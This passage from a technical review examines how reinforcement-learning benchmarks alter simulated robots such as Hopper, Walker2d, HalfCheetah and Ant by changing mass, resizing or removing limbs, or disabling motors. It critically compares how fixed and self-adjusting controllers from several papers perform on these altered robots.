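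HalfCheetah's torso can be made up to 98 per cent lighter but only 10 per cent heavier. The suite spaces its test robots evenly over each range, so most have torsos that are lighter than normal, and an average score mainly reflects performance on those. Only HalfCheetah's back thigh has a range centred near its normal mass. Zouitine and colleagues took these ranges from earlier experiments with M2TD3, a robust training method, so the gap on the Hopper may come from those experiments.

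Other ranges are so narrow that mass hardly matters. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (2022) multiplies HalfCheetah's torso mass by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 and disables one of its six motors, which makes 18 altered robots. Ten per cent of the torso is about 0.6 kg, or 4.5 per cent of the robot's mass, so differences in return across the 18 robots probably depend mostly on which motor is disabled.

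### The torso-mass test

Researchers varied torso mass during training before Pinto and colleagues made changes in mass a common test. *EPOpt* (2016) trained Hopper controllers on robots with randomly drawn torso masses, ground friction, foot damping and armature. Pinto and colleagues objected that nobody can list every parameter that might differ between training and use. They trained on the nominal robot and added a second network, the adversary, which pushed the robot. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, and training alternated between the two networks.

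Their idea was that a controller which withstands well-chosen pushes should also withstand changes in physics. For mass there is a direct link. Adding a mass $\Delta m$ to the torso has the same effect as applying an extra force

$$F = \Delta m\,(g - a),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the acceleration of the added mass. The force pulls down and resists every change of speed. The adversary could imitate this on HalfCheetah, where it pushed the torso and both feet. On the Hopper it pushed only the foot, so there the test asked for robustness to a kind of force that the controller had not met in training.

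Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per robot from different random starting points, both with the adversary and with TRPO, a standard algorithm that preceded PPO. They then changed the torso's mass and measured the return without further training. The adversarially trained controllers kept higher returns across the altered masses. Pinto and colleagues also tested the Hopper and HalfCheetah on grids of mass and friction values, and the adversarially trained controllers again had higher returns at most settings.

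Some of this lead may be unrelated to the change in mass. The best adversarially trained controllers already scored higher on the unaltered HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418). The best Hopper controllers of each kind were almost level, at 3,590 and 3,614, which would make the Hopper a cleaner comparison. But adversarial training also gave a higher average over all 50 Hopper runs, so a curve averaged over runs would show a lead there even at the original mass.

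The test was still in use in 2023, when *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* varied mass and friction together on all three robots, with 10 training runs per method. It reported clear gains for its own method on Hopper and HalfCheetah but not on Walker2d.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the same Hopper alterations to avoid picking ones that favoured their method. They leave training unchanged and add caution only during the test. They first train an ordinary controller for 125,000 steps on the unaltered Hopper, using a method that also learns to predict the robot's next state. During the test, a planner uses these predictions to look up to 40 steps ahead. It shifts each predicted state, within a small fixed radius, towards the state where the controller's own estimate of future return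 is lowest. It then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic forecasts. The planner cuts a forecast short when predictions from several learned models diverge, because the forecast is then unreliable.

Herremans and colleagues trained five controllers and ran each for 20 episodes per setting. With the pessimistic planner, returns fell less as the torso's mass moved away from normal. Planning without the pessimistic shifts gave little or none of this benefit on the Hopper, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from the pessimism rather than the extra computation. The method needs careful tuning, though. Performance held up for radii between 0.045 and 0.075 but dropped at 0.12, and forecasts of more than 70 steps became useless as errors built up. The researchers tuned the settings until robustness stopped improving, so the scores may be somewhat better than a user would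 get on an unfamiliar fault.

Planning speed is a harder limit. With forecasts of only 20 steps, choosing one action took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on the graphics processors tested. The Hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds. The simulation can pause while the planner runs, but a physical robot with the same timing would need a planner at least 11 times as fast.

### Training on a narrow range of densities

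Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested much larger changes. They trained HalfCheetah with torso densities between 750 and 1,000 and tested it between 50, about the density of packing foam, and 2,000. Their hypothesis was that controllers fail on new robots because they memorise details of the training robots. To discourage this, they passed the observation $s$ through a noisy encoding $z$ and charged the controller for the information it kept:

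$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s) \,\|\, q(z)\big) \big].$$

Here $R$ is the return and $q$ is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoding departs from $q$, and so how much it reveals about the observation. A high $\beta$ from the start makes it hard for the controller to learn a good policy, so Lu and colleagues started $\beta$ at zero and raised it gradually.

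Both the standard PPO controller and the one with the bottleneck earned lower returns at densities outside the training range. The bottleneck improved returns at most test densities, with the largest gains at low ones. These gains are probably overstated, because the paper seems to have used the test densities to choose the best stage of training: its plots rank each stage by its test return.

It is also unclear what masses these densities produced. If the experimenters changed the torso's mass after loading MuJoCo's standard HalfCheetah, the test torsos weighed between about 0.3 and 12.7 kg, and the low-density robots were light overall. If they edited the density in the model file and left its fixed total mass in place, every robot weighed 14 kg and the torsos weighed between about 0.6 and 8.7 kg. In that case, the legs at the lowest density would have been three-quarters heavier than normal,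 and the controller's success at low densities would show that it could swing heavy legs under a light torso, not that it could cope with a lighter robot.

Lu and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by scaling the mass of a simulated humanoid's whole body. They trained with factors from 0.8 to 1.25 and tested with factors from 0.5 to 1.55. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the average return on unseen settings was about 30 per cent higher than the baseline's. However, they also scaled the joints' damping over the same ranges, so this gain was measured under changes to both mass and damping.

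## Missing and resized limbs

Resizing a limb changes its reach as well as its mass, so a foot may hit the ground later than the controller's gait allows for, or not at all. Researchers shrink a limb drastically to imitate a missing one, because a trained controller no longer fits a robot with parts deleted.

### Why the limb stays on

The Farama Foundation lists an angle and a speed for every motorised joint among Walker2d's observations. Deleting the right leg, which has three of these joints, therefore removes six of the 17 observations and three of the six actions. The remaining robot has as many observations and actions as Hopper.

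An experimenter could keep the old network by filling the six empty inputs with zeros and discarding the three unused commands. But a healthy leg that is straight and motionless also produces six zeros, so these inputs would not show that the leg was missing.

Modular controllers can handle the complete removal of a limb. *DMAP* (Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis, 2022) discusses several, including Shared Modular Policies (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020), which put a copy of the same small network at every joint. Each copy reads its own joint, exchanges messages with its neighbours and outputs one command. Deleting a limb also deletes its copies, and the remaining copies still match the remaining joints, though the robot may not walk well. Chiappa and colleagues note that NerveNet, a modular design with a different policy for each type of joint, needs further training before it works on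 a new body.

### Walker2d with "no right thigh"

Wen and colleagues print the model-file lines for a Walker2d with "no right thigh", an edit modeled on the value-guided filtering experiments. The table compares the edited robot's right leg with the nominal one. The masses are calculated with the capsule formula at the default density.

| Right leg | Nominal | "No right thigh" |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh length | 0.45 m | 0.005 m |
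| Lower-leg length | 0.50 m | 0.745 m |
| Hip to ankle, leg straight | 0.95 m | 0.75 m |
| Ankle height at the start | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Thigh mass | 4.06 kg | 0.56 kg |
| Lower-leg mass | 2.78 kg | 4.01 kg |
| Whole leg, with foot | 10.0 kg | 7.7 kg |

The right leg is still present, but it is 20 centimetres shorter than the left, and its lower leg is 50% longer than before. The thigh has become a ball about 10 centimetres across, because the edit shortens the capsule without changing its radius. No accident would produce such a leg, since a robot that lost its thigh would also lose the lower leg and foot.

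The hip and knee hinges are now 5 millimetres apart, so the leg can't fold in the middle. Both motors still work, but they act in series, so the joint angles add up but the torques don't. The ball between the hinges has very little inertia, so if the two torques differ, it probably spins until one of the joints reaches its limit. A controller trained on the nominal robot routinely sends different commands to the hip and the knee.

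The shorter leg also brings the robot closer to the height at which an episode ends. The torso starts at 1.25 metres, according to *walker2d env*, the robot's documentation page. At that height the soles of a nominal Walker2d are 4 centimetres off the ground, so it stands at about 1.21 metres with straight legs. On the altered right leg alone, it would stand at 1.01 metres. The episode ends at 0.8 metres, a threshold chosen for the nominal robot, so the margin shrinks from 41 centimetres to 21. A knee bend or stumble that wouldn't end the nominal robot's episode can now count as a fall.

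Without the longer lower leg, the robot could not stand high enough on that side to satisfy the rule. A leg with a 5-millimetre thigh and a normal lower leg would hold the torso at about 0.77 metres, so the episode would end however well the robot balanced. Gymnasium lets experimenters lower the height threshold, but the nominal and altered robots would then have different termination rules, and part of any difference in return would come from that change.

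In Wen and colleagues' experiments, an early fall by the altered robot affects the training data and not the final score, because that robot is their source domain. They used SAC to record a million transitions on it, and an early fall leaves fewer examples of recovery in that data. In a zero-shot test on the altered robot, the same fall would directly reduce the controller's return.

### HalfCheetah with "no thighs"

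The "no thighs" HalfCheetah has the same kind of edit on both legs. Each thigh's end points are 0.14 millimetres apart, its radius is still 4.6 centimetres, and the knee moves up to the hip. The knees are about 25 centimetres below the hips in the standard file, so each leg loses that much reach.

The printed edit doesn't lower the torso to match. Unless something else in the file does, the feet start more than 30 centimetres above the ground, compared with roughly 10 on the nominal robot. The robot then falls for about a quarter of a second, or five actions, before its feet can push against the ground. The fall takes up little of a 1,000-step episode, and HalfCheetah doesn't end the episode if the robot lands badly. But the robot lands harder than the nominal robot does at the start of an episode, and with a fixed controller it may tip over.

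HalfCheetah's fixed total mass has another side effect. When the two thighs shrink from about 1.5 kg each to 0.33 kg, the compiler spreads the difference over the other parts, which become 21 per cent heavier. The torso and head go from 6.25 to 7.57 kg. The robot meant to be missing both thighs therefore has a heavier trunk on shorter legs.

*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still uses these edits and prints the same thigh lines for both robots. It also shortens the lower part of each of Ant's two front legs to a quarter of its normal length. As in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the altered robots supply extra data, and testing is done on the nominal ones.

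### Milder changes of size

Gym-extensions, a 2017 collection of modified Gym robots, makes much smaller changes. Its documentation, *Continuous Mujoco Modified OpenAI Gym Environments*, defines a "big" body part as having 1.25 times the normal mass and width, and a "small" one as having 0.75 times. Changes apply to both sides, so a "big thigh" robot has two big thighs. The definition doesn't include length. If length is unchanged, the same joint angles put the feet in the same place as on the original robot.

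At constant density, widening a Hopper's thigh by 25 per cent in the model file would make it 61 per cent heavier, and narrowing it by 25 per cent would make it 46 per cent lighter. Matching the definition, in which mass and width both change by 25 per cent, therefore requires changing the thigh's density too.

Lyu and colleagues' benchmark resizes each body part at three levels. Walker2d's lower leg shrinks to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 of its normal length, and the thigh grows "accordingly". If the thigh makes up the whole difference, the foot stays at its normal height and only the knee moves. At the hardest level, the robot would have an 85-centimetre thigh and a 10-centimetre lower leg. It would keep even legs and its normal standing height, unlike the "no right thigh" robot, so the two edits test different things.

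For HalfCheetah's torso, the levels are again 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The code for the middle level halves the torso's length, keeps its thickness and moves the hips closer together. If the hardest level follows the same pattern, the hips are only 20 centimetres apart. In the robot's rest position, the back knee is 16 centimetres in front of its hip and the front knee is 14 centimetres behind its own, so the knees would cross. On a physical robot with these proportions, the legs would collide. The simulator lets them pass through each other because the standard file only enables collisions between HalfCheetah's parts and the floor.

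When Lyu and colleagues shrink the Hopper's foot to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 of its original size, they scale both its length and its radius, so its mass falls with the cube of the scaling factor. The smallest foot weighs 0.34 kg instead of 5.32 kg.

Their enlarged Hopper torsos are harder to interpret. They describe these as 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 times the original size, with lengths of 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80 metres. The nominal torso in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* is 0.40 metres long, so these lengths are only 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 times the original. The stated multiples would be correct if the original torso were 0.32 metres long, or they may refer to the radius, which MuJoCo's files list under the attribute `size`. The torso's mass depends heavily on which interpretation is right.

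| Level | Stated multiple | Stated length | Multiple of 0.40 m | Mass if only the length changes | Mass if the radius grows by the stated multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 0.48 m | 1.2 | 4.3 kg | 10.2 kg |
| Medium | 2.0 | 0.64 m | 1.6 | 5.6 kg | 24.3 kg |
| Hard | 2.5 | 0.80 m | 2.0 | 6.8 kg | 47.5 kg |

On the second reading, the hard torso alone weighs three times as much as the whole nominal Hopper. The benchmark's model files would show which reading is right, so anyone rebuilding these robots from the written description should check them first. Lyu and colleagues give the same multiples and lengths for Walker2d.

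### Random bodies, and a cheetah that ignored gravity

Chiappa and colleagues randomly vary the length and thickness of a robot's body parts in every training episode. They use versions of Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant in PyBullet, a different physics simulator from MuJoCo. A parameter $\sigma$ sets the range of variation, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ each dimension can be up to 50 per cent smaller or larger than normal. Of the planar robots, HalfCheetah has seven such dimensions, and Hopper and Walker have five each.

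Some HalfCheetahs with very thin, light limbs learned to move their legs extremely fast and travel forward without touching the ground. The cause was probably numerical error, because a normal motor accelerates a very light limb too quickly for the simulator's time steps to capture. To prevent this, Chiappa and colleagues let HalfCheetah's limbs become at most 30 per cent shorter and thinner than normal at $\sigma = 0.5$. If a limb's mass is proportional to its volume, this raises the minimum mass of a limb from about an eighth of normal to about a third.

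This behaviour shows why a high return on a robot with shrunken limbs needs a second check, such as a video or a record of ground contacts. It appeared in PyBullet and may not occur in MuJoCo. But the reward for running depends on forward speed, so training will favour any simulator error that makes the robot faster.

The main experiment compared controllers that received different information about the body. The simple controller received only the current state. The "oracle" also received the true body dimensions. RMA (rapid motor adaptation) estimated the oracle's internal summary of the body from the last 30 steps, about half a second. DMAP also used the last 30 steps, but it had a separate small network for each joint and an attention mechanism that learns how much weight each network should give to each sensor. Chiappa and colleagues trained five controllers of each kind and scored them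 on 100 new bodies per setting, without training on those bodies. The table gives mean returns, which are not comparable with returns in MuJoCo.

| | HalfCheetah, σ = 0.1 | HalfCheetah, σ = 0.5 | Walker, σ = 0.1 | Walker, σ = 0.5 | Hopper, σ = 0.1 | Hopper, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,633 | 482 | 1,909 | 397 | 1,807 | 863 |
| Oracle | 2,203 | 668 | 1,780 | 625 | 1,859 | 919 |
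| RMA | 2,197 | 595 | 1,750 | 579 | 1,859 | 730 |
| DMAP | 2,261 | 669 | 1,229 | 743 | 1,842 | 953 |

With small changes, information about the body hardly matters on the Hopper, and the simple controller is the best of the four on the Walker. With large changes, DMAP matches or beats the oracle on all three robots. The simple controller's deficit may be slightly exaggerated, because the other three were trained with a value estimator that received the body's dimensions as input, which Chiappa and colleagues report helped slightly.

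Returns fall steeply for every controller as the range widens, partly because of the unusual bodies themselves and partly because training on a wide range of bodies makes a controller much slower on nearly normal ones. On HalfCheetahs with changes of at most 10 per cent, the oracle trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ scored 834, compared with 2,203 for the one trained at $\sigma = 0.1$. On the more varied bodies, the oracle trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ did better, scoring 668 compared with 100 for the other.

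In a separate test, Chiappa and colleagues shortened one limb of the Ant in steps until it was gone. DMAP's return fell steadily, by a similar amount whichever limb they shortened. Controllers trained with larger changes performed better, although none had trained with a limb shortened by more than 50 per cent.

### Diagnosing jammed joints and missing toes

Verma and colleagues give the controller an explicit diagnosis of the fault. Their 2019 experiments in MuJoCo use the four-legged Ant and a six-legged robot, with the jammed joints described earlier and a missing "toe" (the lower part of a leg).

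They model the missing toe by shrinking its size to 0.01. They give the original size as 0.8 for the Ant, but Lyu and colleagues' listing gives the Ant's lower legs a radius of 0.08, so 0.8 is probably a mistake. If the edit changed only the radius, it left a rod 2 centimetres thick and more than half a metre long, which could still reach the ground. That would be a far milder fault than losing the toe. On the six-legged robot they also set the missing toe's touch sensor to zero, which removes a contact signal but doesn't stop the remaining part from carrying weight.

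A robot can have up to two faults, on different legs. With $n$ legs and two types of fault, the number of possible conditions is

$$1 + 2n + 4\binom{n}{2},$$

which counts the healthy robot, every single fault and every pair. This gives 33 conditions for the Ant and 73 for the six-legged robot.

To diagnose a fault, Verma and colleagues run a healthy simulated robot alongside the damaged one, from the same starting state and with the same controller, which they trained on the healthy robot. They record the difference between the two robots' sensor readings at each step. A recurrent neural network processes these differences in order and picks one of the conditions. After 50 steps, it was right 96.8 per cent of the time on the Ant and 87.6 per cent on the six-legged robot, compared with 84.3 and 47.8 per cent after 10 steps. A fault in a leg that has barely moved has little effect on the readings,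 which may be why the robot with more legs needs longer.

The diagnosis becomes an extra input to a second controller, trained with PPO across all the conditions. Verma and colleagues compared this controller with a PPO controller that trained on the same faults but received no diagnosis. The diagnosis raised the average reward for forward movement by 60.7 per cent on the Ant and 31.5 per cent on the six-legged robot. On the six-legged robot, however, the controller without a diagnosis did at least as well in about a quarter of the conditions. On the Ant, the gain was larger when the two faults were on opposite legs than on neighbouring ones.

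This is good evidence that knowing the fault helps a controller that has trained with it, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar damage, because the test used the same faults as training. Verma and colleagues expect the network to match an unknown fault to the most similar known one, but they leave this for later work. The comparison controller also had no memory of earlier steps, so the experiment can't show whether a diagnosis helps more than any other record of recent movement would.

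The healthy simulated twin would be harder to use outside a simulator, since a physical robot drifts from its simulation even when nothing is broken. With only the damaged robot's own readings and no twin, the network was still 92.8 per cent accurate after 50 steps on the Ant and 82.2 per cent accurate on the six-legged robot.

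## Fixed and self-adjusting controllers tested without retraining

Verma and colleagues gave their controller a diagnosis that named the fault. Other controllers receive no diagnosis and either run unchanged or adjust to how the robot has moved over the last few dozen steps. In a zero-shot test, a self-adjusting controller may change its behaviour during the scored episode, but any reward it loses while adjusting lowers its score.

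A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which robots the controller trained on. Suppose a HalfCheetah runs well with a dead back thigh motor. If its controller trained only on the healthy robot, the gait happens to tolerate the loss. If the controller trained with each of the other five motors disabled in turn, it has already been trained to run on five motors, and the test shows whether that training carries over to the loss of a different motor.

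### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how controllers perform when the test robot differs from the training robot. They used HalfCheetah and Hopper from Roboschool, whose robots are modelled on MuJoCo's, and varied motor power, torso density and friction. Each robot had three versions. The fixed version kept the default values, the random version drew new values every episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version drew every value from just outside that range. For example, HalfCheetah's torso density was 1,000 in the fixed version, 750 to 1,250 in the random version, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version.

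They trained controllers for 15,000 episodes on each version and tested them for 1,000 episodes on each, which gives nine combinations. An episode counted as a success if the robot walked 20 metres. Packer and colleagues preferred this to the return because a heavier torso changes the energy cost, and with it the reward, but not the distance. They condensed the nine success rates $S$ into three numbers, where the first letter stands for the training version and the second for the test version:

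$$\text{default} = S_{FF}, \qquad \text{interpolation} = S_{RR}, \qquad \text{extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{FR}\,S_{FE}\,S_{RE}} .$$

The extrapolation score combines results from controllers trained on one robot with results from controllers trained on many. Success rates of 90, 60 and 10 per cent in the three tests would give a score of 38, and so would 38 per cent in all three. The score therefore doesn't measure how much varied training helped on the extreme robots.

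Packer and colleagues compared two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), with two specialised methods built on them, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt updates the policy using only the worst tenth of episodes. RL² feeds past actions and rewards into a recurrent network, which can use them to adjust its behaviour. RL² had one practice episode on each test robot before the scored one, so its test was few-shot. The table gives mean success rates over five runs, in per cent.

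| | HalfCheetah: default | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Hopper: default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 99.8 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 88.0 | 62.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Their main finding was that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones. This is a fair summary of all six tasks, four of which are simple control problems such as balancing a pole, but it doesn't fit the two legged robots, the HalfCheetah and the Hopper. EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation and extrapolation scores on both robots. However, it was unreliable on the Hopper, where the spread of its default score is about what would result if three runs nearly always succeeded and two nearly always failed. EPOpt with A2C never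 succeeded on either robot. A more robust result is that plain PPO, trained on varied HalfCheetahs, already succeeded 95 per cent of the time on new robots from the same range.

In videos of the HalfCheetah, controllers trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward, took shorter, stiffer strides, and could recover after falling on their faces. This may explain how varied training helped. They were also slower, which the standard HalfCheetah reward would penalise but a 20-metre target does not.

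### Updating a model of the robot at every step

A fixed policy has to use one gait for every robot. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to predict the robot's next state and used those predictions to plan. When a motor fails, the predictions become inaccurate, and the errors contain information about the fault.

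Let $\theta_*$ be the network's weights after training. At step $t$, the method takes the last $M$ transitions and makes one correction,

$$\theta'_t = \theta_* + \alpha \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1} \log \hat p_{\theta}(s_{m+1} \mid s_m, a_m)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_*},$$

where $\hat p_\theta$ is the predicted distribution of the next state and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the thigh motor is dead, the uncorrected model predicts that a strong command will swing the thigh. The recent data shows no such swing, so the correction reduces the predicted effect of that command. A planner then uses the corrected model to compare candidate sequences of actions (2,500 of them, 15 steps long, for HalfCheetah) and carries out one action. At the next step, the weights return to $\theta_*$ and the process repeats with newer data.

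An ordinary network would need far more data and many corrections to learn a new body. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore chose the starting weights $\theta_*$ by meta-learning. During training, they corrected the model on $M$ past steps, measured its error on the next $K$ steps, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce this error. For HalfCheetah, $M$ and $K$ were both 32. They called this version GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner). A second version, ReBAL, uses a recurrent network that updates an internal memory while keeping its weights fixed.

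HalfCheetah trained with a randomly chosen joint disabled in each episode. One test disabled a joint that had always worked in training, and another switched the disabled joint partway through an episode. The comparison controllers trained on the same varied robots, so any advantage for GrBAL can't simply be due to seeing more faults. GrBAL outperformed both an ordinary predictive model and one that made the same kind of correction without meta-learning. On an Ant whose leg failed during the run, it also beat a model trained with unlimited data from the test condition.

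The comparison with TRPO, which learns a policy directly, is less informative about adaptation because all methods had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, which is very little for TRPO. When Nagabandi and colleagues gave policy-learning methods about two days of experience, one that also used meta-learning roughly matched their own method on HalfCheetah and beat it on the Ant. They say their method needs 1,000 times less data, but the durations they give imply only 16 to 32 times less.

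The researchers also tested GrBAL on a small, physical six-legged robot. They trained it on about 90 minutes of the robot moving randomly across carpet, styrofoam and turf with all its legs attached. On those surfaces, GrBAL followed a path about as well as the ordinary model. After the researchers removed a leg, GrBAL kept the robot much closer to the path than the ordinary model did. It also performed better on slopes and when the robot pulled a load.

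### Encoding recent movement as a context vector

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that one correction could both identify a change and predict its effects. They gave the first job to a separate network, an encoder $g$, which turns the last $K$ transitions into a list of ten numbers called a context vector:

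$$z_t = g(\text{last } K \text{ transitions}).$$

The predictive model $f$ receives $z_t$ along with the state and action. No weights change during the test. When a motor fails, the recent transitions change, which changes $z_t$ and therefore the predictions.

Nobody tells the encoder which robot it is dealing with. It learns what to include in $z_t$ from the loss

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\Big[\log f(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,z_t)+\beta\log b(s_i\mid s_{i+1},a_i,z_t)\Big],$$

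where $b$ is a second model that predicts backwards, from the next state to the current one, and $\beta$ sets its weight. One vector has to serve for $M$ steps in both directions, so it pays to encode lasting properties, such as weight, and ignore the details of a single stride. Simply feeding past transitions into the predictive model didn't work as well. On HalfCheetah, it lowered returns even on the training robots.

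The HalfCheetah experiments scaled the mass of every body part and the damping of every joint. A second robot, CrippledHalfCheetah, had a disabled motor. The table gives mean returns over five runs. "Ensemble" is a group of predictive models used together for planning.

| | HalfCheetah: training | Moderate | Extreme | Crippled: training | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 | 1,847 | 1,917 | 1,228 |
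| Ensemble with context | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 | 3,295 | 2,619 | 1,294 |
| GrBAL | 117 | −44 | −95 | 152 | −9 | 17 |
| ReBAL | 1,087 | 658 | 397 | 702 | 905 | 833 |
| PPO | 2,043 | 808 | 574 | 2,060 | 1,224 | 782 |
| PPO with context | 2,652 | 1,224 | 1,021 | 2,357 | 1,454 | 1,025 |

The context vector produced a better controller even on the training robots, which explains part of its advantage. It also helped the ensemble keep more of its return as the robots became less familiar. On the extreme HalfCheetahs, the ensemble retained 56 per cent of its training return with context and 33 per cent without. On the extreme crippled robots, the gain from context almost disappeared.

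GrBAL's returns are surprisingly low, given that it performed best in its original comparison. Lee and colleagues used the original code but corrected the model on 16 past steps instead of 32 and trained it in a different set-up. The result shows that GrBAL is sensitive to its settings or its data, but it is weak evidence that correcting weights works less well than encoding context.

### How far the test robots are from the training robots

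*Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) keeps the context vector but gives the predictive model several output layers, or heads. For each stretch of training data, only the most accurate head learns. The heads gradually specialise, so that one predicts the lightest HalfCheetahs and others predict the heavier ones. In testing, the planner uses whichever head has best predicted the last ten steps.

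They also trained and tested on much wider mass ranges than Lee and colleagues. The values below multiply the robot's normal mass.

| | Training masses | Test masses |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 0.75, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15, 1.25 | moderate: 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 1.6; extreme: 0.2, 0.3, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Seo and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 0.25, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.1, 0.15, 2.75, 3.0 |
| Seo and colleagues, Hopper | 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.375, 1.75, 2.0 |

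A HalfCheetah at half its normal mass is a test robot in the first row and a training robot in the second. Every "extreme" heavy robot in the first row has a mass between two of the training masses in the second. The training masses in the second row do not include the robot's normal mass.

On the four HalfCheetah test masses, the specialised heads reached an average return of 19,280, compared with 2,224 for the plain ensemble. ReBAL and GrBAL again showed no significant gain over the ensemble. The lightest robot has 30 times as much motor torque per kilogram as the heaviest, so the light robots could account for most of the total return. A high average therefore doesn't establish that the controller coped with extra weight.

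Seo and colleagues also trained an Ant with one of three legs crippled and tested it with the fourth leg crippled. Their method earned 3.5 times the return of the single-head context model. The Ant's four legs are alike, so the held-out fault is roughly a training fault rotated by 90 degrees. The controller still has to learn a different pattern of movement, because the direction of travel stays the same. HalfCheetah's front and back legs differ in size and strength, so a held-out joint is a stricter test there.

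*Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Dunion and colleagues, 2024) adds more crippled robots to the benchmark of Lee and colleagues. Training masks one front joint, the moderate test masks a back joint, and the extreme test masks two joints. The method also learns a context vector, but it groups episodes by return, pulling together the encodings of a robot's highest-return episodes and pushing away those of its low-return episodes. The vector is meant to indicate which style of movement to use, such as running or crawling.

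The gains were largest on the extreme tests. On the crippled Walker, adding the method to a context-based controller raised the return in these tests from 3,041 to 4,280. The method made almost no difference on the intact Hopper, where one style of hopping works at every mass.

Controllers did not always score lower on tests labelled "extreme" than on "moderate" ones. On the crippled HalfCheetah, the same controller scored 1,143 on the moderate test and 1,540 on the extreme one. Results varied so much between runs that the order may be chance, but losing a particular back joint could also be worse than losing two others. The labels are also doubtful for the mass tests. Yu and colleagues define moderate values as coming from a range closer to training, which doesn't rule out overlap with the extreme values. In the benchmark they extended, the HalfCheetah masses don't overlap, but both of the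 Ant's test sets contain a factor of 0.4. The Ant's moderate factors, 0.2 to 0.4, are also further from its training range than the extreme ones, 0.4 to 0.6, so the two lists are probably swapped. Comparing scores across these tests therefore requires the actual values as well as the labels.

These returns also do not measure how much the damage reduced performance. The same controller had a return of 3,575 on the crippled Hopper and 1,492 on the intact one during training, so something other than the fault must differ between the two set-ups.

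### A motor that fails during the run

A fault present from the first step gives a controller time to adjust before the robot is moving fast. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the fault more abrupt by disabling a motor after 200 steps, and they counted only the reward earned afterwards. Those 200 steps last 10 seconds in the standard HalfCheetah environment but only 1.6 seconds in Hopper.

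The LDG (latent dynamics geometries) method encodes the last 50 steps and passes the encoding to a policy trained with SAC. As in the work of Lee and colleagues, the encoding is trained to help predict the next state. An extra loss pulls together encodings of movement from the same simulated robot and pushes apart those from different robots. Training therefore requires knowing which recordings come from the same robot, but not the robot's mass.

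All the controllers trained on robots with varied mass, damping and motor strength, but never with a dead motor. The table compares LDG with domain randomisation, which has no memory of past steps, and with two versions of RMA (rapid motor adaptation), one that receives the robot's true physical parameters and one that estimates a summary of them.

| Return after the failure | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
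|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 182 | 739 | 1,593 | 1,533 |
| RMA, true parameters | 149 | 364 | 2,913 | −7 |
| RMA, estimated | 394 | 292 | 2,862 | 72 |
| LDG without the extra loss | 255 | 238 | 2,291 | 729 |
| LDG | 596 | 952 | 2,071 | 1,003 |

LDG did best on the Hopper and Walker2d. The true parameters helped little on these two robots, perhaps because the parameter list has a single motor-strength value for the whole robot and so can't represent one dead motor. On the Ant, LDG did worse than domain randomisation, which can't adjust.

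On HalfCheetah, LDG fell behind both versions of RMA and its own simpler variant. Xu and colleagues suspect that the extra loss smooths the encoding too much for a robot that needs quick, forceful responses. LDG also trailed on the unaltered HalfCheetah, with a return of 8,022 against 9,281 for the version of RMA with estimated parameters, so the deficit was not specific to the fault. When each controller's unaltered return is scaled to the remaining 800 steps, LDG kept roughly 32 per cent of it, compared with 35 per cent for domain randomisation, 39 for RMA and 44 for LDG without the extra loss.

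LDG's failure scores also depend heavily on its window length. With windows of 10, 30, 50 and 70 steps, its return on the damaged Walker2d was 236, 393, 952 and 1,489. Its return on the Ant was highest with 30 steps, at 1,733, which would have beaten domain randomisation. These differences are larger than most gaps between methods, so the ranking on any one robot is tentative.

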